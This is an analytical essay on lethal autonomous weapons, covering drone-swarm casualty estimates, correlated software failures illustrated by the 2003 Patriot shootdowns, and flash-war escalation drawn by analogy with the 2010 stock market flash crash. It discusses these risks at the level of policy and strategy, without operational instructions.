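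In a rebuttal that Turchin summarises in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Russell and three colleagues argued that nations may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is hard, and that terrorists could get hold of many drones and use them in a coordinated attack. They also expected larger drones to carry small ones most of the way and release them at the last moment.

The two sides disagreed less about small attacks than about large ones. Scharre noted that terrorists already had access to the basic technology. Russell told Crowder (2017) that a treaty would work by keeping large quantities off the market, as the chemical weapons treaty does even though those weapons are easy to make. They disagreed mainly about whether states would produce such drones by the million and whether anything could stop that many.

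### What has happened since

For several years Scharre seemed right about production. A sceptic commenting on the online forum essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that three years after the film, nobody appeared to be publicly developing such drones. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers on global catastrophic risk at Cambridge, cited a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade.

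The war in Ukraine proved that forecast wrong. Ukraine's defence ministry said that in 2024 it bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through video goggles, and that it planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. The forum essay *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* puts the price of an explosive drone at around $500 and attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes. So governments do mass-produce cheap lethal drones, but these are battlefield weapons and are larger than the drones in the film.

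At the front in Ukraine, each drone in the air usually still has its own pilot, often with other people helping to arm and navigate it. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields, had a pilot for each of its 117 drones. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some Ukrainian crews used software from a company called Swarmer to fly groups of drones, usually three at a time, with tests of up to 25. Three people could then do a job that had taken nine, which is still far from one person releasing thousands of drones.

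Onboard autonomy in both armies mostly helps with the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone onto it even if jamming cuts the link. These attacks are human-directed, though Russia's V2U loitering munition may be an exception.

Pilots may be less of a bottleneck than Russell's argument implies. Ukraine's planned purchases for 2025 come to about 12,300 drones a day. If each pilot flew 16 sorties a day, as in the illustration, about 770 pilots could use them all. Real pilots fly fewer because they need to move, hide and rest, but an army of hundreds of thousands can train several thousand pilots. For such an army, the supply of drones is a serious limit even when people fly every one. A small group with money but few recruits would gain much more from autonomy than such an army would.

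The largest salvos have consisted of long-range drones. Ukraine's air force counted 810 drones, including decoys, in a Russian attack on the night of 7 September 2025, and reported shooting down or jamming 747 of them. Reported deaths that night were in single figures, which shows that more drones do not necessarily cause more deaths. However, Russia had aimed the drones mainly at fixed sites rather than individual people, so the attack is weak evidence of what 810 anti-personnel drones could do.

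American and Chinese programmes have tested larger groups of drones than anyone is known to have used in combat. In a test the Pentagon announced in January 2017, American aircraft released 103 small unarmed drones that made decisions collectively. Kallenborn reports Chinese tests of 119 fixed-wing drones and of 1,000 rotor drones. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but press reports put deliveries by then in the hundreds. Chinese state media say the Jiutian, a large jet drone that first flew in December 2025, could carry about 100 smaller ones. The Jiutian is close to the carrier Russell and his colleagues predicted, but a demonstration flight does not show that the small drones could find targets by themselves.

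### Range, shelter and defences

Small drones have short ranges. Turchin estimated in 2018 that a cheap one flies for about ten minutes and covers one or two kilometres. The Switchblade, an American loitering munition, weighed 2.7 kilograms and had a range of ten kilometres. Attackers therefore have to bring small drones close to the victims by truck, ship or aircraft, and the carrier may cost more than the drones and is easier to find. Larger batteries, engines or explosives extend the range or the damage, but they also raise the price and make the drone easier to hit. Rain, snow, cold and even modest wind can ground small drones or blur their cameras.

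People can also go indoors. A charge small enough for a palm-sized drone does little damage to a wall, and nets can stop a drone that has to touch its victim. Shelter would probably cut deaths sharply after the first few minutes, so an attacker would need surprise and have to release most of the drones at once. Turchin replies that people cannot stay in basements for more than a few days and that swarms could wait or break through weak points. However, waiting uses energy, and small drones carry little of it.

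Jamming the operator's radio link does not stop autonomous drones, but defenders can still disrupt messages between drones in a swarm, feed the drones false data or interfere with satellite navigation. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone products, including guns, lasers, nets and microwave weapons, but notes that many were unproven. In one model he describes, eight drones could overwhelm an American destroyer's defences and hit it about four times, though jamming considerably reduced the number of hits.

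Ukraine reported stopping 92% of drones in September 2025. If defences stopped the same share of the 80,000 drones in the earlier illustration, about 6,400 would get through, and if half of those killed someone, 3,200 people would die instead of 40,000. But Ukraine has had years of practice, and its figure is for big drones that fly for hours and give plenty of warning. A city at peace, attacked from a few streets away, would stop far fewer.

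For terrorists, simpler methods may be good enough. A commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* thought that acquiring drone weapons could be harder than driving a truck into a crowd, but that drones let an attacker threaten many more people with a small payload. Armed groups have learned to use drones. The Islamic State made more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul. In January 2018 a group attacked two Russian bases in Syria with homemade drones. Kallenborn counts 13 drones and Turchin 31, both far fewer than the thousands in the film. Russia claimed it had stopped them all without injuries, while Turchin reports millions of dollars in damage.

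### How many drones a global catastrophe would need

Turchin starts with the extreme case of killing everyone. He assumes ten billion people and one drone for each, at $30 per drone with no failures, for a total of $300 billion, excluding delivery. He thinks no state would spend more than about $100 billion on such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost $10 or less. The drones would also have to get past defences and have a range of around 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of carriers. Some government would have to build them to attack civilians. At his estimate of 100 grams each, ten billion drones would weigh a million tonnes. At the rate Ukraine planned to buy drones in 2025, buying ten billion would take more than 2,000 years. Turchin concludes that drones alone are unlikely to cause extinction, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

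Maas and colleagues use a much lower threshold for a global catastrophe, at least one million deaths across several regions. They discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that a drone attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. He assumes $100 per drone and a 50% success rate, so the attacker needs 200,000 drones for $20 million, and then doubles that amount to cover delivery. A North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million, so the drone attack would cost roughly as much as one warhead, excluding the cost of missiles and of developing a bomb. But at $500 per drone and a 10% success rate, the same attack would cost $1 billion.

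Maas and colleagues judged a million deaths unlikely in the near term, partly because industry could not make enough drones. That reason is now much weaker. If half the drones each killed one person, a million deaths would take two million drones, less than half the number Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. If one in ten did, it would take ten million, or a little over two years of purchases at that rate.

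Their other reasons are stronger. The attacker would have to deliver the drones secretly to several regions and surprise the defenders in each. It would also have to prefer drones to nuclear or conventional weapons, which most states capable of such an attack already have. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could prepare an attack of that size undetected. A state that already kept millions of autonomous drones for its own defence would face fewer of these obstacles. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which fleets of tens of millions of drones, already armed and in place, guard hostile borders.

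## How one error becomes many wrong attacks

If an army has ten thousand identical drones, any defect in their software is in all of them. The defect may never cause harm. If it does, the total harm depends on how many drones are in action and how much each one does before somebody stops it.

### Damage potential

Scharre defines a failure as anything a weapon does that its operator did not intend, whether the cause is a bug, a broken part, an untested environment, an enemy's interference or the operator's own mistake. Damage potential is how bad a failure could get, regardless of how likely it is. It depends on how dangerous the task is (a 2,000-pound bomb is worse than a taser), how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. It also depends on the time to corrective action, which is how long a failure lasts before a person stops or corrects it. For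 a whole force, Scharre also considers how many weapons of the same type are in operation.

He gives no formula, but his description can take this form:

harm = weapons sharing the fault × harm per wrong attack × the smaller of (attacks the ammunition allows) and (attacks per minute × minutes to correction)

A weapon that covers more ground can make more attacks per minute, because it comes across more things it could mistake for a target. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) sorts 565 risks of military autonomy into 13 categories, one of which is for a mission's duration and geographic extent. A mission that lasts long or covers a wide area can take a weapon into conditions its planners never assessed.

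Suppose 50 launchers share a fault that makes them attack the wrong targets. Each carries 16 missiles and fires two a minute, and each wrong attack kills three people. If someone stops the launchers after five minutes, each has made 10 wrong attacks, and 1,500 people are dead in total. Stopping them after one minute would reduce that to 300. After eight minutes the launchers are empty and 2,400 people are dead, so a stop order after that point prevents no deaths.

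A runaway gun is a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, until it runs out of ammunition. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* borrows Scharre's comparison of autonomous weapons to runaway guns and points out that a gunner can at least break the ammunition belt or point the gun somewhere safe. It adds that software can do the same kind of damage without being defective, if it correctly applies a bad rule.

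The formula gives a worst case because it assumes that every weapon with the fault meets the conditions that trigger it, that all of them start failing at the same time, and that every attack from then on is wrong.

### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and recognition software to find radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition exist. The other two are imaginary drones that hunt for radars, fire missiles at them and return to base. Only one of the drones needs a person to approve each target.

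The same software fault would have different results in a HARM, a Harpy and an autonomous drone. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew chose, so it endangers a friendly radar only if that radar is in its view during that time. A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back, but it can destroy only one target. An autonomous drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

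Suppose an army uses 20 of each weapon, all with a fault that makes friendly radars look hostile. Each weapon encounters a friendly radar every 30 minutes on average, and each drone carries four missiles. The operators of the drones that need approval take ten minutes to notice the problem and accept every request until then.

| Weapon | Time in which it can go wrong | Attacks it can make | Wrong attacks by 20 weapons |
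|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 1 | About 3 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 1 | 20 |
| Drone that needs approval | 10 minutes | 4 | About 7 |
| Autonomous drone | 8 hours | 4 | 80 |

The figure for HARM is probably too high, because the missile doesn't search as the others do, and its crews could stop firing after the first mistake. The figure for the drones that need approval depends almost entirely on the operators. There may be no wrong attacks if they check each target properly, but there are 80 if they approve everything for two hours, the same number as with no operators.

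The army could also limit the damage by releasing the Harpies in groups of five. Each launch is a separate decision, so if the first group attacked the wrong targets, the crews could hold back the other 15.

### A thousand people and a thousand machines

A thousand soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. Scharre thinks this variety protects armies against mass failure.

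Suppose 1,000 operators make one attack each, and each has a 1% chance of making an error, independently of the others. They make 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)), and the chance of more than 20 errors is less than 1 in 500. The identical weapons in the earlier illustration also average 10 errors, but they have a 99% chance of making none and a 1% chance of a shared fault that causes 1,000.

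A good safety record is weak evidence that a risk of this kind is low. If the army installs new software before each round, and each installation has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, there is a 37% chance that it will see no faults in 100 rounds. It might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that its weapons were nearly perfect.

Real machines have failed together in this way. According to Scharre, when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew the line existed, but their tests had not shown what the software would do there. An enemy can also look for a shared fault. If they learn which false signal fools one weapon, they can send it to all of them when failure would do the most harm.

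An army could buy half of its weapons from a second maker with different software. If each version had an independent 1% chance of a fault, the average would stay at 10 wrong attacks per round, but a fault in one version would cause 500 instead of 1,000. All 1,000 attacks would go wrong only once in 10,000 rounds. In practice the gain would be smaller. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

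### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to a contractor's engineer whom Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley was a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years. Patriot operates much lower, among aircraft, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but it had no effect.

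During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were trying to pick out a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

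The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as HARM does. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have, so the target profile was far too broad.

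Other safeguards failed. The Tornado should have answered a coded radio challenge that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones, but its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft could also have answered a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded that code. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The ministry found that they had followed their rules, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

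A person approved this shot, so it was a human-directed attack, but the approval added little protection. Suppose the software mislabels one aircraft in 1,000, the radio check fails one time in 100, and an operator wrongly approves one attack in 100. If these failures are independent, all three happen for one aircraft in 10 million. If the operator always accepts the software's label, that rises to one in 100,000. The ministry says that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal adds that these operators were newly trained, were watching up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. That success may have made them trust the system more.

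More than one battery had the fault. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar, destroying it without killing anyone.

Commanders then had crews put their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. This precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that the interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, though Scharre reports that army investigators were never certain why it hit the aircraft. The pilot, Nathan White,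 was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Patriot acted as an autonomous weapon in this case because nobody had chosen a target.

The US Air Force then forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and the crews launched no more missiles in that campaign.

Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were against friendly forces, a share that army investigators called unacceptable. But its batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, according to the Defense Science Board. If there were two million, Patriot made that mistake about once in every million chances. With the same two million chances, a weapon that was right 99.99% of the time would have attacked 200 friendly aircraft.

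Scharre argues that people kept two accidents from turning into many, and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more aircraft. The cause of the Tornado's loss could have recurred, but people took ten days to halt the firing, and their first attempt didn't work. At a rate of two shootdowns in two weeks, there would probably have been about two more in the rest of the 30 days if nobody had stepped in. The total stayed low partly because Patriot rarely had a reason to fire, and partly because the broad profile did harm only when an aircraft with a broken transponder descended towards a battery. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles, crews would fire much more often, and a ten-day delay could be disastrous.

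### Two airliners

Human errors have had worse results than Patriot's. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain ordered the launch a few minutes after the airliner had taken off. The commander of a nearby frigate, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. The two officers' different judgments are an example of the human variety that Scharre has in mind, but it did not prevent the attack.

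On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran says the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach their superiors and fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, has called this account incomplete.

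These two errors killed 466 people, compared with three in the Patriot shootdowns, because airliners carry far more people than fighters do. The harm per wrong attack can therefore matter more than the number of attacks. Each error destroyed only one aircraft, but if batteries shared a fault that made them mistake airliners for missiles, they could shoot down several before a warning reached every battery.

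These accidents cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because nobody has counted how often crews rightly held their fire. The human errors also involved machines. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines both airliners alongside the Patriot cases. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the Vincennes disaster partly to software developed with little involvement from the sailors who would use it. The ship's displays, for example, did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work out from successive readings whether it was climbing.

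### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Scharre calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents". The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads too quickly for people to intervene. Small failures can combine to cause an accident even if each would be harmless alone, as the failure of the Tornado's radio equipment and the battery's missing codes might have been.

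On this view, requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling. Better testing also helps, but it cannot find every error. Scharre cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody could be sure which ones.

Researchers from a rival school of thought study "high-reliability organisations", which operate dangerous systems with few accidents because they train people well and learn from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and it has never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre accepts this record but doubts that many armies would be as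 careful with large numbers of autonomous weapons.

Ding thinks both schools start too late, because they look at what armed forces do with a system after receiving it. By then its designers have made the decisions that matter most, often without asking the people who will operate it. He thinks frequent feedback from users during development prevents accidents, and cites the software upgrades used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as an example.

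His argument fits the Patriot case well. Hawley knew about the problem with the automatic mode 11 years before the shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board said that training exercises had repeatedly shown the radio identification system performing poorly. These were known faults that nobody had fixed, rather than an unforeseeable combination of small failures. The false missile track on 2 April fits Perrow's theory better. That theory is also hard to use for planning, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not whether to expect one a year or one a century. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 flights, and its managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. The shuttles flew 135 times in total, and two were lost.

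### Shared training, quick repairs and lower averages

Soldiers vary less than the contrast with identical machines suggests, because armies try hard to make them behave alike. Patriot crews across the force learned to trust the same software and followed the same rules, so another crew might well have fired at the Tornado too. Even a slight tendency to err together matters a lot. If the errors of the 1,000 operators had a correlation of just 0.05, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise from about 3 to about 22. Bad intelligence could have a similar effect by sending many careful crews to the wrong address. The worst case is still worse with machines, because identical software given identical inputs will usually make the same error every time.

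A second reply to Scharre is that once engineers find a shared fault, they can correct it in every weapon with one update, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one and do it again when new ones arrive. The Patriot's history supports this. Hawley reports that after 2003 the army changed its training to teach crews to question the system, but did not make the courses much longer, and he still thought them too short for such a complex job.

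Updates do not always arrive in time. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's software became less precise the longer it ran without a restart, and this battery had been running for about 100 hours. Ding says that specialists knew of the fault and had already written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. An update can also miss some machines. In 2012, one of the trading firm Knight Capital's eight servers kept its old code after an update.

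Machines may still make fewer errors on average, as Scharre concedes. Suppose better engineering halves the chance of a shared fault to 0.5% per round. The machines would then average 5 wrong attacks per round against the operators' 10. Over 100 rounds, they would make about 500 fewer wrong attacks, saving about 500 lives if each wrong attack kills one person. But the army would also face a 39% chance of at least one round in which all 1,000 attacks went wrong.

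A thousand wrong attacks in one afternoon can do things that the same number spread over years cannot, such as destroy an army's own air force or start a war with a neutral country. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should choose autonomous weapons, but that average should include the losses from such events, which nobody can reliably estimate.

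## What happens when automated forces react to each other

A mistaken attack can do far more harm if the other side's weapons respond to it. Two automated forces might then keep attacking each other even though neither government wanted to fight. Writers call this a flash war, meaning escalation too fast for people to intervene. The name comes from the "flash crashes" of financial markets. ECFR's *Flash Wars*, a commentary from a European think tank, describes these as events in which one automated system reacts to another, a third reacts to that, and so on. The best-known flash crash hit the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

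### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, investors were already worried about European government debt, and the main share indices had fallen by more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the two American agencies that regulate these markets, the company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume every minute, whatever the price. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand. This time the sale took 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

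High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try never to hold much, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster, as CNNMoney (2010) explains. In 14 seconds near the low point, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

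The company presumably chose the 9% rule because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But the program's own sales counted towards the volume. If each contract it sold changed hands more than 11 times within a minute, the program would sell more than one extra contract in the next minute for each one it had sold, since 9% of 11.1 is about 1. This rough calculation leaves out all other trading, but it shows how a rule that looks harmless can cause a program's sales to trigger more sales.

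The sudden part of the crash was a fall of 5 to 6%, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Accounts often describe a fall of nearly 10% in a few minutes, but that is roughly the indices' total drop from the previous day's close to their lowest point.

By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's computer then paused trading in them for five seconds, under a rule the exchange's managers had set in advance. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their level before the crash. Many individual shares and funds took longer to settle. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in them made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The market closed about 3% down. People trading without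 computers have caused worse crashes. American share prices fell by about 13% on 28 October 1929 and did not regain that year's peak until 1954.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed the large sale and the way other programs reacted to it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini trades on that day and the three days before. It found that the high-frequency traders, 16 accounts with nearly 29% of the day's volume, did not change their behaviour when prices fell. Together with slower traders in the same business, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

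This suggests that the crash could have happened without a malfunction. The high-frequency programs traded as they did on calm days, and a test of any one of them might have found nothing wrong. However, the regulators relied partly on an early version of the study, so it does not independently confirm the official account.

Other researchers disagree about the sale itself. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the big seller never placed orders that accepted the going price, which would make it an unlikely cause of a rapid fall. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders did. In 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London. According to Encyclopedia.pub, his software had placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to two counts in 2016,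 but how much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute. An enemy could similarly send false signs of an attack to a force that responds automatically.

### What carries over to war

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, the German arms control researchers Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two drone swarms stationed close together during a political crisis. Each side's software has a split second to evade or strike back, because it could lose the whole swarm by waiting. If one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it may fire, and the other side's software then fires back. Neither side could have tested how the two systems would interact, since a realistic test would need the enemy's software.

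Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that experience would solve the problem. Armies replace their software to stay ahead, so lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their replacements. Armies also have a reason not to make a weapon fully predictable, because an adaptable enemy could exploit it. Trading firms can watch their rivals' programs at work every day, but the weapons of two hostile armies may rarely interact before a crisis.

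Markets have an authority over everyone who trades, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists between states. All E-mini trades, for example, pass through one exchange, which can stop them at once. Altmann and Sauer credit the authorities' circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall, with containing the crash. However, Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators as finding that no market-wide circuit breaker was triggered. Those required a fall of about 10%. The five-second pause was a separate safeguard belonging to one exchange. The SEC and the exchanges then added pauses for individual shares, but these did not prevent another flash crash on 24 August 2015. It took several attempts to find safeguards that worked, even with a single authority and plenty of data.

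A trading pause imposed by an exchange also applies to every trader. An army that paused its own weapons for five seconds would suffer all the losses in that time if the enemy kept firing. But an army that holds its fire gives the enemy less to react to, whereas a trading firm that withdraws takes a buyer out of the market and can make prices fall further.

Shares can regain their value and exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can reverse the deaths caused by a missile strike. Fighting is safer than trading in one respect, because weapons run out: a missile works only once, while traders can resell the same contract repeatedly. Distance also slows escalation, because cruise missiles fired from hundreds of kilometres away take tens of minutes to arrive. A war could escalate within seconds only if the forces were already close together, as in Altmann and Sauer's example, or if the attacks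 took almost no time to arrive, as with cyberattacks.

### A model of escalation

Suppose, for illustration, that each side answers every attack with 1.2 times the force it received. After 20 exchanges, the force has grown to 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times the original. This takes 20 hours if each exchange takes an hour, which is long enough for the two governments to talk, but only 200 seconds if each exchange takes ten seconds. If each side instead answers with 0.8 times the force it received, the 20th answer is about 1% of the first attack, and the fighting dies out at any speed. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on how strongly each side responds, while the speed of the exchanges determines whether people have time to intervene before it has grown.

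The table assumes that the first attack uses 10 drones and that people need five minutes to stop the exchange.

| Each side answers with | Drones launched in five minutes, one hour per exchange | Drones launched in five minutes, ten seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the force received | 10 | About 50 |
| The same force | 10 | 310 |
| 1.2 times the force received | 10 | About 14,200 |

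Few armies would have thousands of drones within reach of each other. If each side had 500, the side that attacked first would run short after 160 seconds under the 1.2 rule. By then the two sides would have launched about 975 of their 1,000 drones, so the shortage would end the exchange only after most of the harm was done.

Whether the fighting grows depends on the product of the two sides' multipliers. If one side answers with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the fighting shrinks. One government can therefore keep an exchange from growing if it holds back enough, but bad sensors can undo this restraint. Suppose both sides intend to answer with 0.9 times the force they received, but their sensors count 30% more attackers than there are. They would actually answer with 1.17 times the force, and after 20 responses it would have grown 23-fold.

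Altmann and Sauer cite a harmless example of runaway growth. In 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers used programs that set each price as a multiple of the other. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the second at 0.998 times the first's, so the price rose by about 27% each round. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $23 million in about 55 rounds. The programs changed their prices roughly once a day, and neither seller stopped them for weeks, though either could have done so at any time.

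Governments can also fail to stop a slow escalation they are watching closely. In 1914 people directed every step, and more than five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's entry into the First World War.

### A wargame, and what speed does to people

The American research institute RAND ran a wargame of a conventional conflict for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players had AI and autonomous systems and could set how autonomous these were. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

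The players also used the settings to show the other side their resolve. A threat is more believable if the government making it cannot easily hold its weapons back, so governments have a reason to hand control to machines even when they do not need the speed. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. If one side held its fire for ten minutes as a gesture, the other side's software might treat the lull as a good moment to attack.

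The game says little about how likely a flash war is. It was one exercise in a study that RAND itself calls exploratory, and the designers of any wargame have to decide how quickly and how strongly the machines react, which can largely settle the outcome. It is better evidence about the players, who chose the settings themselves. (Wargames in which language models take the players' place, as in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), mainly concern the advice that leaders might get from AI.)

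Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, considers speed separately from the loss of human control, according to GovAI's summary of one of his talks, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. The distinction is useful because speed can do damage even when people make every decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article mainly about nuclear weapons, he argues that time pressure makes people rely on quick intuition instead of careful reasoning.

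### Reasons to doubt that a flash war will happen

Horowitz also thinks many warnings about AI and escalation assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders dislike limiting their options in a conflict, and armed forces want equipment that works, so both have a motive to stop weapons from striking back without permission. He accepts that there is too little evidence so far to settle the question.

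No flash war has occurred, although automated air defences have been in service for decades. This record offers limited reassurance because Patriot and Phalanx shoot at the incoming missile, not at whoever launched it, and so give the enemy's weapons little to respond to. In the model, their multiplier is close to zero. A flash war needs weapons on both sides that automatically strike back at the attacker, and few such forces have ever faced each other. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems can already fire automatically at the source of an attack. They also accept that swarms will not always cause escalation, and they do not expect this kind of escalation where only one side has swarms.

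States can write restrained rules without a treaty. An army could let its weapons destroy incoming drones freely but require a person's approval before they attack the drones' launch site. It could also make them pause after a fixed number of shots. Rules like these have little downside when the army can tolerate losing what it has deployed. But if commanders expect to lose a whole swarm by waiting, they will want a stronger automatic response, and they may not know how restrained the enemy's rules are.

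Agreements between rivals could reduce that uncertainty. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Armed forces would use it to share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. Altmann and Sauer considered a stricter agreement that would limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and prohibit attacks on some targets. They thought that no state with such weapons would accept it, because it would mean giving up too much military capability.

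Specialists also disagree about whether losing machines provokes governments less than losing people. The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes one camp that thinks uncrewed weapons do not escalate conflicts because they put fewer soldiers at risk, and another that expects them to make unintended escalation more likely. American responses give the first view some support. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth over $100 million, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and US forces struck more than 85 targets in return. The two cases involved different presidents and opponents, but RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed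 ones also supports the first view.

Governments may take more risks with machines for the same reason. If losing a drone is half as likely to cause escalation as losing a crewed aircraft, but drones get into three times as many dangerous encounters, the total risk of escalation rises by half. Trump's restraint also depended on having time. He said he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due, after asking how many people would die. A force ordered to respond automatically would have struck before he could ask.

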